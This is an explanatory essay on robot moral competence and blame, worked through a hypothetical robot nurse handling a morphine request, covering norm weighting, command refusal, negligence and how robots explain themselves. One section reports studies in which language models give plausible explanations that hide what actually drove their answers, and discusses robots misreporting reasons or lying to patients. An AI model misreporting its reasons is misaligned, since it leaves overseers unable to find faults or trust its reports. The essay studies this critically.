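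In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) provide a method for a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot to weigh conflicting norms. They write the norms in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, so a norm can require that no human is ever injured. They describe the robot's world as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each and the probability that an action leads to each next state.

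At every step, the robot chooses an action and which norms to suspend. Suspending a norm adds a penalty equal to its weight. Kasenberg and Scheutz set the weights by hand: 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to the robot and 40,000 for preventing injury to humans. The robot multiplies each penalty by 0.99 for every step of delay, so later penalties count slightly less. It looks for the plan with the lowest expected total penalty.

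In one scenario, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. Waiting means suspending the cleaning norm three times, for a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97. Vacuuming the puddle would carry a penalty of 200, so the robot waits, and cleans the other room meanwhile if it needs cleaning. In another scenario, broken glass is on the floor, and the human has a 12.5% chance of walking into the room at each step. Ignoring the glass for one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. Vacuuming it damages the robot, but the penalty is only 200, so the robot vacuums.

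The glass scenario closely resembles Learned Hand's test. The damage to the robot corresponds to the burden of the precaution, and 0.125 × 40,000 corresponds to the probability of injury times its size. But the scenario assigns the weight to the norm rather than to the harm, so a cut toe and a severed artery both count as 40,000.

In the last scenario the robot can warn the human, who may be on the phone, so the warning carries an expected penalty of about 4 for interrupting. Leaving the glass where it is forever adds a total discounted penalty of 100. The sum of 104 is less than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot gives its warning and never cleans up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz present this as the right outcome, but few people would call it reasonable to leave broken glass on the floor permanently. The result also depends on the discount factor. If it were 0.999 instead of 0.99, the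 penalty for leaving the glass would be about 1,000 and the robot would vacuum it up. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable.

They also acknowledge that computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms. At each step, there are 16 ways to keep or suspend four norms, and more than a million ways for twenty. The robot must also know all the probabilities in advance. Scheutz had earlier argued that calculations of this kind would fail in dilemmas because suitable numbers would not be available in time. Expressing the norms in logic lets people see what the robot is weighing, but someone still has to supply the numbers.

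### Refusing a command

Some conflicts begin with an order. Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, consider it critical that robots can reject commands that violate norms and could harm people. In an earlier paper, Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that a robot should check before it complies:

1. Knowledge: does it know how to do what the person wants?
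2. Capacity: is it physically able to do it, now and normally?
3. Priority and timing: can it do it right now, given its other goals?
4. Social role: does its relationship to this person oblige it to obey?
5. Permissibility: would doing it violate a norm?

In their implementation, the robot adopts a goal if its role obliges it to and nothing permits it to decline. It may always decline a goal that could harm a person or a robot. Some goals are reserved for an administrator, so an ordinary supervisor cannot order them.

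Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the system on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing near an edge. A person told it to walk forward. Its sonar detected no surface ahead to stand on, so it refused and gave that reason. When told again, it replied that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked forward at the next command.

The promise worked because the safety rule allows exceptions. But the rule does not require the robot to check whether the promise is credible, or whether the person is close enough to keep it. On a ward, a patient could similarly claim that the doctor has already agreed. A hospital could address this by using the system of roles to let only a doctor create an exception for drugs, but the robot would then have to verify who is speaking.

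### The robot nurse from start to finish

No single system combines all these parts for a hospital, but together they show how a robot might handle the morphine request. The robot first has to recognise the context from the time, the bed, the chart and the patient's words, which together should activate the norms about medication and severe pain. If the software classifies the scene as ordinary restlessness at night, it will activate norms about comfort, and the robot will rearrange her pillows instead of addressing her request for morphine.

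Next, the robot needs the right norms. A written protocol can supply the rule that it must not raise a dose on its own. It might have to learn the duty to report severe pain at once by watching staff, and it won't learn this if they usually leave such reports until morning.

The robot then checks the request against the five conditions. It knows how to give morphine, is able to do so, and has the time. But a patient has no authority to order a higher dose, and giving one would violate a norm, so the robot refuses. If it stops there, the patient is still in pain, and none of the five conditions requires it to consider what else it could do for her. The norm about pain therefore has to create a separate goal for the robot.

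With that goal, the robot can compare its options as the vacuum cleaner did. Suppose, with invented figures, that each step lasts ten minutes and the supervising doctor will be back in two hours. The penalties are 10 for each step of severe pain, 20 for disturbing a second doctor, 500 for an unauthorised dose and 100,000 for serious harm. An extra dose would end the pain but has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. The second doctor has an 80% chance of answering and getting the patient relief within twenty minutes; otherwise the patient waits the full two hours. Later penalties count in full to keep the sums short.

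| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Give the extra dose | 500 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,500 |
| Withhold it and wait | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| Withhold it and ring a second doctor | 20 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 120 = 60 |

Ringing is the best action, as it would be for a competent nurse. It remains best for any penalty between 2.5 and 370 per step of pain, so the exact weights matter much less than whether the robot is able to ring at all. Without that option, the robot has to choose between giving and waiting, and its choice changes once the penalty exceeds 125 per step. A designer could adjust the weights carefully and still get a bad result because the robot had no way to ring.

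The last step is to carry out the plan and revise it. Kasenberg and Scheutz compute a response for every state in the robot's model, so the robot can still act when a call goes unanswered, provided the model includes that state. If the second doctor answers but says something ambiguous, the model may have no state for that, and the safe course is for the robot to find a human nurse.

### Norms from training text

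In 2019 Malle and Scheutz judged the moral competence of robots at the time to be rudimentary at best. Many research robots of 2025 and 2026 use a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text, to interpret what people say and plan what the robot should do. Some of these models also take in camera images and produce the robot's movements directly. Such a robot gets its norms from patterns in the training text and from further training in which developers reward the responses they prefer, rather than from intervals like the one for talking in libraries. It also gets norms from written instructions that the developer or the hospital supplies.

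A language model can help a robot handle a wider range of situations. If a visitor brings a birthday cake with lit candles to a patient on oxygen, the model can connect the candles with the fire risk even if no programmer listed cakes. Because many texts about hospitals mention on-call doctors, it can also suggest calling one. This makes the robot less likely to overlook an option. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018) says that norms written in logic carry over well to new environments, but only if those environments share a basic set of propositions. A robot with no proposition for "candle" cannot apply any norm about candles.

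Training on a wide range of texts does not teach a robot how a particular ward works. The texts reflect the times and places in which people wrote them, and the robot won't have the local protocol unless someone adds it to its instructions. A hospital can change a sentence in those instructions in a minute, but it is harder to know whether the robot will then behave differently in every relevant case.

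A language model is harder to verify than a list of weighted norms. An engineer can read the vacuum cleaner's four norms and their weights, calculate that it will leave the glass on the floor, and correct the weights before anyone buys the robot. With a language model, engineers mostly have to test many situations, and a patient may phrase her request in a way that no test included. The written instruction "never raise a dose without approval" influences the model's output but does not make a violation impossible. If someone asks the robot why it acted, the model can produce a fluent answer that does not match what led to the action. The Action Manager's record at least lists the steps it took and the overrides it proposed.

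The explicit systems also have a weakness here, because an engineer can verify only how the robot behaves in its model of the world. If the perception software wrongly classifies the patient as asleep, the robot will follow the norms for sleeping patients even if its logic has no errors.

Designers can combine the two approaches by letting a language model propose a plan and having a separate program check each action against a list of forbidden ones, much as the Action Manager does. This works well for the dose limit, because the limit is a rule and a locked cabinet can enforce it whatever the model proposes. It works less well for the duty to take reasonable care of a patient in pain, because that duty is a standard and no list of forbidden actions can capture it. The robot would still depend on the language model to identify when someone should call a second doctor.

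## How blame is worked out when harm was not intended

When a robot nurse fails to call a second doctor, any harm that results is unintended. People rarely call such failures "wrong". In *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2021) sampled 100 uses of "morally wrong" from a large collection of American English, and only one referred to arguably unintentional behaviour. But people do blame one another for accidents, so blame is the everyday judgment closest to a finding of negligence.

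### A sequence of questions

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe blame as the result of a sequence of questions, which they call the Path Model. People first notice that something has violated a norm, which in the haystack case is the burning of Vaughan's cottages. They then ask whether an agent caused it. If lightning had started the fire, Vaughan might have been angry, but he would have had nobody to blame.

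If an agent caused the harm, people ask whether the agent meant to. If Menlove had lit the hay on purpose, people would want to know his reasons, since a good reason can justify an act and a selfish one makes it worse. If the fire was an accident, they ask whether he should have prevented it (obligation) and whether he could have (capacity). Capacity includes being able to foresee the harm and physically able to stop it. According to the model, people blame someone for an accident only if they think that person had both the obligation and the capacity to prevent it.

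People usually settle obligation first because it takes less information. Everyone knows that drivers must avoid pedestrians, but finding out what a particular driver could see takes some investigation. Knowing about a risk can also create an obligation to take special care. Five weeks of warnings gave Menlove both knowledge of the risk and a stronger obligation.

Suppose the robot nurse gives the extra morphine and the patient stops breathing. The robot gave the dose on purpose, so people will judge that act by the robot's reasons, and relieving severe pain is a respectable one. Because it did not intend to stop her breathing, they will judge that outcome by whether the robot should and could have prevented it. They can therefore blame the robot mildly for giving the injection but heavily for the harm that followed.

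People do not always distinguish intended from unintended effects. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, cite experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe in which participants judged side effects that harmed the environment to be intentional, but not those that helped it. If the robot's log shows that it estimated the danger and went ahead, some people may call the harm intentional without asking whether the robot could have prevented it.

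### Where everyday blame differs from negligence

The questions about accidents closely match the parts of a negligence claim. Obligation corresponds to duty, and the agent's causal role corresponds to causation. The agent's ability to foresee the harm corresponds to foreseeability, which Malle and colleagues call the basis of the legal concept of negligence. Physical capacity concerns whether the agent could have taken a precaution.

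Under the Path Model, blame for unintended harm depends on what the particular agent could have foreseen. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, Menlove was liable for the fire regardless of what he could have foreseen. If he really lacked the intelligence to understand that damp hay could catch fire, the model predicts that people would not blame him.

This difference could be large for robots, which lack some abilities that every nurse has. A robot whose microphone cannot pick up laboured breathing could not have noticed that the patient was in trouble. Her family might not blame the robot for missing this, but a court comparing it with a competent nurse could still find its conduct inadequate.

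### Evidence for the order

Guglielmo and Malle (2017), in *Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame*, tested the order of the questions in two ways. In one, participants read about a bad event and could ask anything they liked before deciding who or what was to blame. In the other, the researchers offered them particular kinds of information, and participants accepted or declined each offer, sometimes with only two seconds to decide. They report that across three studies, people were most likely and quickest to seek information in the predicted order, even under time pressure.

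The results were least clear-cut for unintended harm. Participants often asked whether the agent could have prevented the harm, but they also asked for background details and whether anyone else had been involved. Questions about other people are likely to be common when the agent is a robot, because a robot has a manufacturer, an owner and usually a supervisor.

Monroe and Malle looked for evidence that people treat intended and unintended harm separately. They told participants, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people assume was an accident, and asked how much blame he deserved. Participants then learned either Eric's reasons, which implied that he meant to do it, or whether he could have prevented it. Participants took longer to revise their judgments after learning his reasons, as one would expect if they had to reconsider whether he meant to do it. The delay persisted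 when most cases required them to reconsider intention in this way, so surprise is unlikely to explain it.

Researchers have more evidence about capacity than about obligation. From the age of four, people blame someone more for harm that person could have foreseen. Few studies vary obligation, because most of the stories researchers use involve someone who obviously had an obligation. However, Malle and colleagues cite Hamilton (1986), who reported that people higher in a hierarchy have stronger obligations to prevent bad outcomes and receive more blame when those outcomes occur.

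Blame also depends on which precautions come to mind. In an experiment by Creyer and Gürhan (1997), participants blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the researchers drew attention to the option of wearing seat belts. A robot that records the options it rejected gives investigators a list of such precautions. It could therefore be blamed more than a human nurse who never thought of them.

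### Do people decide on blame first?

The psychologist Mark Alicke argues that people often react to an event or a person first and then interpret the facts to justify the blame they already want to assign. In one set of studies, he and his colleagues described a homeowner who shot a man he took for a burglar. Participants blamed the homeowner more if the man turned out to be his daughter's boyfriend than if he was a burglar with a long criminal record. Nearly all of the difference was associated with judgments that the homeowner had been negligent. Alicke thinks people make these judgments afterwards to justify their blame.

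Malle and colleagues reply that the man who shot the boyfriend had acted on a false belief, so people could reasonably wonder whether he had checked carefully enough. They also point to studies in which a comparison group learned nothing about the victim. If people wanted to blame the shooter, learning that the victim was the boyfriend should have raised blame above that group's level. It typically did not do so significantly, whereas learning that the victim was a burglar lowered blame. In four other studies, people reduced their blame after hearing mitigating facts as readily as they increased it after hearing aggravating ones.

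This is a good reply about the homeowner, but it does not rule out that outcomes improperly influence blame. Kupfer et al. describe work by Kneer and Machery (2019) in which severe harm led people to infer more negligence. It also led them to impose stiffer penalties after the researchers had controlled for perceived negligence. Malle and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of only 0.17 between severity and blame, so the effect is usually small. It can still matter in a close case, as it did for the mock jurors who judged the therapist more harshly when the patient became violent.

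In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Barbara Spellman suggests that blame, causal reasoning and thoughts about what might have happened may influence one another. The evidence for the Path Model is strongest for its claims about what people ask when they lack information, although much of it comes from Malle's own laboratory. The evidence that people answer those questions impartially is weaker. Malle accepts that there is "considerable leeway in inferring what someone could have done or known". The leeway is probably even greater with robots, since few people know what a robot can detect or work out.

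### A formula for the degree of blameworthiness

The Path Model does not give a formula for combining the answers into an amount of blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose one. They compare what the agent did with each alternative it had:

blameworthiness = (p − q) × (N − C) / N

Here p is the probability of the bad outcome given what the agent did, and q is its probability under the alternative. C is the extra cost of the alternative. If the alternative is no safer, p − q counts as zero, and if it has no extra cost, C counts as zero. N must be greater than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less C reduces blameworthiness. The agent's degree of blameworthiness for the outcome is the highest result for any alternative.

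Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider what a person would have had to give up to prevent the harm because of cases like Bob's. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and he did nothing. His choice raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but people do not usually blame someone for refusing to give up their life to save another person.

The formula also applies to one outcome at a time. In another of their examples, six people will die if the agent does nothing. Pulling a lever cannot save five of them but reduces the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. An agent who doesn't pull it has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling it has no drawbacks, 0.8 for the sixth.

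Suppose the robot nurse's extra dose raises the risk of serious harm from 1% to 6%, and waiting for the supervising doctor has a cost of 20 units, mostly because of the patient's pain. These figures are invented. If the robot gives the dose, its degree of blameworthiness for serious harm relative to waiting is 0.05 × 80/100 = 0.04 when N is 100, and 0.05 × 5/25 = 0.01 when N is 25. The risk is the same, but the degree falls by three quarters because the smaller N gives the patient's pain more weight as a reason not to wait. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that this weight is somewhat subjective and expect N to vary with the situation.

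Suppose the robot could also have called a second doctor, at a cost of 5 units and with a 2% risk of serious harm.

| Alternative to giving the dose | Risk avoided | Extra cost | Result if N = 100 | Result if N = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the supervising doctor | 0.05 | 20 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Ring a second doctor | 0.04 | 5 | 0.038 | 0.032 |

The robot's degree of blameworthiness is the higher figure in each column, 0.040 or 0.032. The choice of N now makes little difference because the robot could easily have avoided most of the risk.

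The formula does not depend on the agent's intentions, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action had no effect on that outcome. The robot intended to relieve the pain, because it would not have given the morphine if the drug did not affect pain. It did not intend the harm, because it would still have given the morphine if the drug did not affect breathing.

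### What the formula leaves out

Unlike Hand's test, the formula has no term for the size of the injury. The same increase in risk makes the robot equally blameworthy for a rash and a death, unless someone chooses a different N for each. The formula also has no threshold at which conduct becomes unreasonable. If severe pain is certain when the robot waits but only 10% likely when it gives the dose, waiting has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.9 for the pain. Giving the dose and risking serious harm has a degree of only 0.04, but that does not make waiting the worse choice.

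Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that what they call "blameworthy" may be closer to what others call "responsible". Under their definition, someone who diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five is fully blameworthy for that one death. Most people think diverting the trolley is reasonable, so a high degree of blameworthiness does not by itself show that someone breached the reasonable-person standard.

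For a robot, it also matters whose costs count. The costs mentioned are mostly the agent's own, such as effort, time, emotional strain or death. Waiting costs the robot almost nothing, and the 20 units are mainly the patient's pain. If only the robot's own costs counted, C would be close to zero and the result for waiting would be about 0.05 whatever the value of N. To treat the patient's pain as a reason for giving the dose, the designer must include it in the utilities that the definition uses to calculate cost.

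### Whose probabilities to use

The probabilities in the formula are estimates from before the act, so someone must choose whose to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not always use the agent's own. A driver who has drunk several bottles of beer may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely. A doctor may honestly think a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warning about patients with heart conditions. For the doctor, they would use the probabilities he should have had, which are those he would have had after reading the warning.

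The robot nurse could make a similar mistake. Suppose the patient has sleep apnoea, which makes morphine more dangerous, and the robot has not opened the chart that records it. The robot estimates that the dose adds half a percentage point of risk, but a nurse who had read the chart would estimate five. With N at 100, the robot's degree of blameworthiness compared with waiting is 0.004 on its own estimate and 0.04 on the nurse's.

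Using the estimate the agent should have had brings the formula close to the reasonable-person standard, but the formula then has the same difficulties as the standard. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect considerable disagreement about what probabilities and utilities a "reasonable" person would have. They are also unsure that maximising expected utility is the right way to decide, even if people agreed on the figures.

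For future research, they suggest using a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. If competent nurses' estimates of the added risk ranged from 2 to 10 percentage points, the robot's degree relative to waiting would range from 0.016 to 0.08. This represents the disagreement accurately, but a court still has to reach a verdict. The formula is more useful for identifying what is in dispute, since the hospital and the family can at least establish whether they disagree about the danger of the drug or about how much the patient's pain should count.

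### What a programmed system could have done

The Path Model and the formula both require a judgment about what the agent could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave this judgment partly to the modeller. If someone acts with a gun to his head, the modeller can treat him as having only one feasible action, or count sacrificing his life as a second. In a footnote, they set aside the objection that without free will nobody could ever have done otherwise.

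It is hard to avoid asking whether a robot could have prevented the harm, because engineers may be able to show that its program would always have produced the same action given the same inputs. The answer depends on whether one imagines changing the robot's design, its information or the time it had to compute.

If we imagine changing a robot's design, the robot could have prevented any harm that better software or a better sensor would have prevented. This test is useful for judging the manufacturer, which could have chosen a different design, but it is of little use for judging the robot's own care, because almost any accident looks preventable if we imagine a good enough robot. Even for the manufacturer, the comparison needs a limit, such as what a competent company could have built at the time.

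A robot's design also affects whether blaming it could achieve anything. Malle and Scheutz argue that blame gives the offender reasons not to repeat a violation, so blame would regulate a robot's behaviour only if the robot could learn from it. If the robot's software is fixed at the factory, only the people who can change the software can act on the criticism.

If the program stays the same and the information changes, the question resembles the one about the doctor and the unread warning. In principle, engineers can test a robot in a way that nobody can test a human nurse. They can restore its software to its state before the injection, add the patient's chart and see what it does. If it now rings a second doctor, missing information explains the failure, and they can ask whether the robot should have opened the chart. If it gives the dose anyway, the chart would not have helped.

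The test is less clear-cut when a language model chooses the plan, because such models often select their output partly at random. The robot might ring the doctor in 70 of 100 reruns with the same information it had that night. In a straightforward sense, it could then have rung, but it is harder to say whether a system that fails to ring 30% of the time shows reasonable care.

Blame may also depend on what the robot could have computed in time, given the program and information it had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count cognitive effort as a possible burden and note that calculating probabilities and utilities takes substantial computation. Thirty uncertain yes-or-no facts about a patient allow more than a billion combinations. A robot that needed an hour to find a safer plan could not have used that plan if it had to act within a minute. But it might have had time to recognise that it was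 unsure and call a human nurse, so a lack of computing time does not always excuse it.

These interpretations matter less to a court applying an objective standard than to anyone who wants to blame the robot itself. For that purpose, the robot's information and computing time are the closest equivalents to a person's capacity. The robot could have prevented the harm if the chart was available, it had two minutes to spare and its program would have used what it read. If the hospital never connected the robot to the patient records, and it had no other way to learn about the sleep apnoea, it could not have foreseen the extra danger. In that case, the hospital could have prevented the harm by connecting it.

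## How a robot explains itself and criticises others

The patient's family cannot tell by looking at the robot nurse whether it could read her records that night. They have to ask, and whom they blame will depend on the answer. People constantly criticise someone, listen to that person's side, and then drop the complaint, soften it or insist on it. Malle and Scheutz include communication in moral competence because people regulate one another's behaviour through these exchanges. A silent robot could follow every norm on the ward, but it could not explain why it had refused a request, nor could it warn a colleague who was about to make a mistake.

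### Justifications and excuses

People expect different explanations for intentional and unintentional violations, and Malle and Scheutz argue that robots will have to provide both. A justification presents the agent's reasons for an intentional act as good enough, while an excuse presents the causes of something unintended as reducing the agent's fault. To choose the right one, a robot has to distinguish what it did as planned from what departed from its plan.

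If the robot nurse withholds the morphine, it needs a justification because it does so on purpose. It could tell the patient that a higher dose might stop her breathing, that only a doctor can approve one, and that it has rung the doctor on call. "My software blocks unapproved doses" would also be true, but it would give her the cause of the refusal when she wants the reason for it. If the robot gives a dose twice because a faulty sensor missed the first injection, it needs an excuse. It had no reason for the second injection, so it can only describe the fault and say whether it could have noticed it by checking the chart.

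The extra dose that stops the patient's breathing is harder to classify. Malle and Scheutz count collateral damage as unintentional, a deviation from the robot's planning. But if the robot had estimated the risk and gone ahead, its plan already included the possibility of harm. It can truthfully say that it did not mean to hurt her, but not that it had no way of knowing. It therefore has to justify taking the risk, for example by explaining that she was in severe pain and the doctors did not answer. Learned Hand's test requires much the same, which is why a defence against negligence often consists of justification even though the harm was an accident. An excuse would cover only a danger that the robot could not have discovered, such as unrecorded sleep apnoea.

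### Do explanations reduce blame?

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants overall, that compared robots that only explained why they had acted with robots that also named the norms and values their action upheld. These justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than explanations alone, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The paper concludes that people blame the robot for the particular violation but still credit it with a general ability to make trustworthy decisions. The patient's family might therefore resent the refusal and still be willing to leave her in the robot's care.

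Explanations can also help a robot that refuses a request. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), participants played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. If it explained why, trust recovered better over time, and ratings of its integrity and teamwork rose. Without an explanation, those ratings fell. The game ended too early to show whether successful cooperation would eventually have restored trust anyway.

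An explanation that works for a person may not work for a robot. Vonasch and his co-authors studied the offer of a cookie with $2 included. Such an oddly generous offer can make people suspect hidden risks or bad intentions. The agent explained that it had eaten cookies with friends. Participants found this implausible from a robot, which made them more suspicious, less trusting and less likely to accept. A robot nurse that consoled a patient by saying it had once had an operation too would probably have the same problem.

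When a robot has several true reasons for refusing, it also has to choose which to give. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, showed 97 Americans videos in which someone told a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty or contained water or hot coffee. Each participant saw three requests and picked the best of four refusals for each. Of the 291 refusals picked, 132 gave only the moral reason, 126 gave the moral reason and added that the robot would probably fail, 13 gave only the practical reason, and 20 gave no reason. These preferences did not change with how harmful or difficult the request was.

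Participants already knew what the robot could do, so they may have undervalued the practical information. The preference for a moral reason still makes sense on a ward. If the robot nurse told the patient only that the drug cabinet was locked, she could conclude that the robot would give her the morphine if somebody opened the cabinet. A robot that checks whether it can act before checking whether it is allowed to, and reports the first obstacle it finds, would give this misleading answer.

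### Must the stated reasons be the real ones?

A justification can be sound even if it was not the agent's reason for acting. If a competent nurse would have withheld the dose, a court can find that the robot acted reasonably in withholding it, whatever the robot says afterwards. An excuse depends much more on what actually happened, so a robot that blames a faulty sensor has no excuse if the sensor was working.

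The hospital needs the real reasons in both cases because it must know what the robot will do next time. Suppose the robot says it withheld morphine because no doctor had approved it, when its software had actually classified the patient as asleep. The refusal was correct that night. But the robot will also withhold approved doses from patients it wrongly classifies as asleep, and its explanation gives nobody a reason to look for the fault.

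Experimenters have produced this kind of mismatch in language models. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions after examples whose correct answer was always "A". The models became more likely to answer "A", and justified it with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions for models that write out their reasoning before answering. In cases where the model used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

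These were older models answering written questions with planted hints, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a robot in 2026 would misreport its reasons. But the results do show that a convincing explanation is weak evidence of what produced an action. Engineers can test the robot's claim about the missing approval by rerunning the situation with an approval on file. If the robot still withholds the dose, it had another sufficient reason, and the missing approval may have played no part.

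Asking people whether they like the explanation will not reveal this problem, and people do not always want a robot to be truthful. PsyPost's *Robots that lie* describes a study in which participants judged three kinds of deception. They disapproved least of a robot that lied to a patient, and justified the lie as sparing the patient pain. They were more critical of a robot that pretended to feel pain, and most critical of a cleaning robot with an undisclosed camera. Their disapproval of pretended pain is relevant to how robots apologise. After giving a dose twice, the robot nurse can admit the error, report it and say what will change, but it risks seeming manipulative if it adds that it feels terrible.

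### Questions that seem to accept a forbidden request

A robot can give people the wrong idea about its norms without making any false statement. Many robots ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguity, such as when someone asks for "the cup" and there are two. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, point out that if a person tells such a robot to punch Sean and it asks which Sean, it seems willing to punch one of them. Its moral reasoning might stop it from throwing the punch, but the robot asks the question before that reasoning starts.

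They tested the effect with 58 Americans, who watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, in a laboratory. The first video showed that a computer was running someone's experiment. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, and how permissible the robot would think it was. At first most considered it clearly impermissible. In the next video, half of them saw a man tell the robot to inspect "the computer" and the other half saw him tell it to knock "the computer" over. In both versions the robot asked whether he meant the one on the left or the one on the right.

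Participants then gave the same ratings again. Ratings on both questions rose more among those who had seen the order to knock over a computer than in the inspection group. The difference was about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. The data were more than 300 times as likely if the two videos differed in their effect as if they did not.

It is less certain that the robot's question caused the change. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the man's order could have caused it, since calmly telling a robot to knock over a computer implies that doing so is acceptable. A third group that saw the robot refuse the same order would help separate the two explanations. Participants might also have decided that the computers were unimportant, without changing their minds about the norm. The ratings concerned only what the robot may do, so they do not show that anyone became more willing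 to damage equipment themselves.

The remedy is worth adopting even if the effect turns out to be smaller. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams have the robot apply its moral reasoning to each possible meaning of a request before it replies. Suppose the patient asks for "another one of those" and could mean either morphine or paracetamol. If only the paracetamol is allowed, the robot should offer that and explain why it cannot give more morphine, instead of asking which she wants. Asking could weaken the staff's norms, and a robot that learns norms by watching the staff would then learn the weaker ones.

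### Giving moral advice

A robot asked for advice could apply the norms that people expect robots to follow or those they expect the person asking to follow, and the two can differ. Earlier studies of runaway-train dilemmas suggested that people blame a human less for leaving the train on its course, but expect a robot to divert it and save the larger group. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, used such a dilemma to compare the two kinds of advice.

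In one study, 555 people recruited online read about a repairman in a coal mine who could divert a train with failed brakes, killing one miner to save four. He asked his assistant, either a human or a robot, for advice, and the assistant told him either to divert the train or not to. Participants rated how much blame the assistant deserved for the advice and how much they trusted the assistant, including how capable and reliable they thought it was.

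| Adviser and advice | Blame (0–10) | Trust in capability and reliability (0–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human, switch | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Human, don't switch | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Robot, switch | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Robot, don't switch | 5.3 | 3.9 |

Starr and colleagues conclude that a robot does better when it recommends what people would expect the robot itself to do. Their evidence comes mostly from the trust ratings, because the difference in blame between the robot's two recommendations was inconclusive. But participants also trusted and liked the human adviser more for recommending the switch, so they may have thought this was the better advice, whoever gave it. The figures exclude the 39% of participants in the robot groups who rejected the idea of blaming a robot.

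On a ward, adviser and advisee follow different norms because they have different jobs. The robot nurse is not allowed to raise a dose, but a doctor is. If a doctor asks whether to raise it, the robot has to consider what a competent doctor would do with this patient, and its own ban is irrelevant. The train story does not test this because neither assistant has a rule that the repairman lacks. Starr and colleagues also caution that the advice people like best may not be the most ethical.

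### Who is a robot to criticise?

People sometimes reject criticism they know is accurate by saying it is none of the critic's business. Philosophers call the entitlement to blame someone "standing", and critics can lose it by being hypocrites or by meddling. A robot might lack standing from the start. Malle and Scheutz expect people to see robots as low in status, and people of low status are not always free to criticise. They suggest that a robot should sometimes keep its criticism to itself unless, for example, someone's safety is at risk. In rescue, military or police teams, a robot might have to earn enough trust before it may monitor the others and enforce norms.

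The robot nurse needs much less standing to warn than to blame. If it sees a human nurse about to inject morphine without the required second check, it can remind her of the check and offer to call a colleague. This requires only that the robot be right and have the hospital's permission, just as a smoke alarm needs no moral status to warn people of a fire. Telling her afterwards that she was careless requires more, because it treats the robot as someone to whom she owes better conduct. Even if the robot has never skipped a check and so is no hypocrite, she could reasonably reply that it has never been tired at the end of a shift and does not risk its job when it makes a mistake. The hospital cannot give her a reason to accept the robot's blame, even though it can order her to listen to its reports.

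The reminder also matters most for negligence. If she ignores it and the patient is harmed, she will struggle, as Menlove did, to claim that nobody warned her. If the robot noticed the missing check but stayed silent because of her rank, its conduct would fall short of a competent nurse's.

How forcefully a robot should speak depends on what is at stake. Hanson and colleagues cite Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), who found that robots became less likeable when the politeness of their response did not match the severity of the violation. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, similarly reports that people's trust in AI advisers depended on how well the advisers' style of communication suited the seriousness of the situation. However, Hanson and colleagues also warn that a robot that closely follows people's expectations when it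 refuses commands may reinforce sexist stereotypes about politeness.

Malle and Scheutz think a robot may have to express its criticism with some intensity, because a coldly worded verdict on a man who hit a child could upset the people who hear it. But a robot that acts outraged comes close to the pretended pain that participants in the deception study disliked. It can show how serious a matter is in other ways. The robot nurse could mention a missing signature once, in private, but it should interrupt a tenfold overdose immediately, in front of the patient if necessary, and keep calling for help until someone stops the injection.

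## Whether people judge robots by the standard they use for humans

People would severely blame a human nurse who watched a colleague inject ten times the prescribed dose and said nothing. They might blame a silent robot nurse less because it is only a machine, or more because it can't use fear of a senior colleague as an excuse. Researchers have studied such reactions since at least 2012, mostly by giving people short stories in which a human or a robot does the same thing.

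### A robot that scored a game wrongly

In an early experiment with a real robot, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid from the Japanese research institute ATR (*Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?*, 2012). The session included a scavenger hunt with a $20 prize. Robovie scored the hunt wrongly and denied the students the money.

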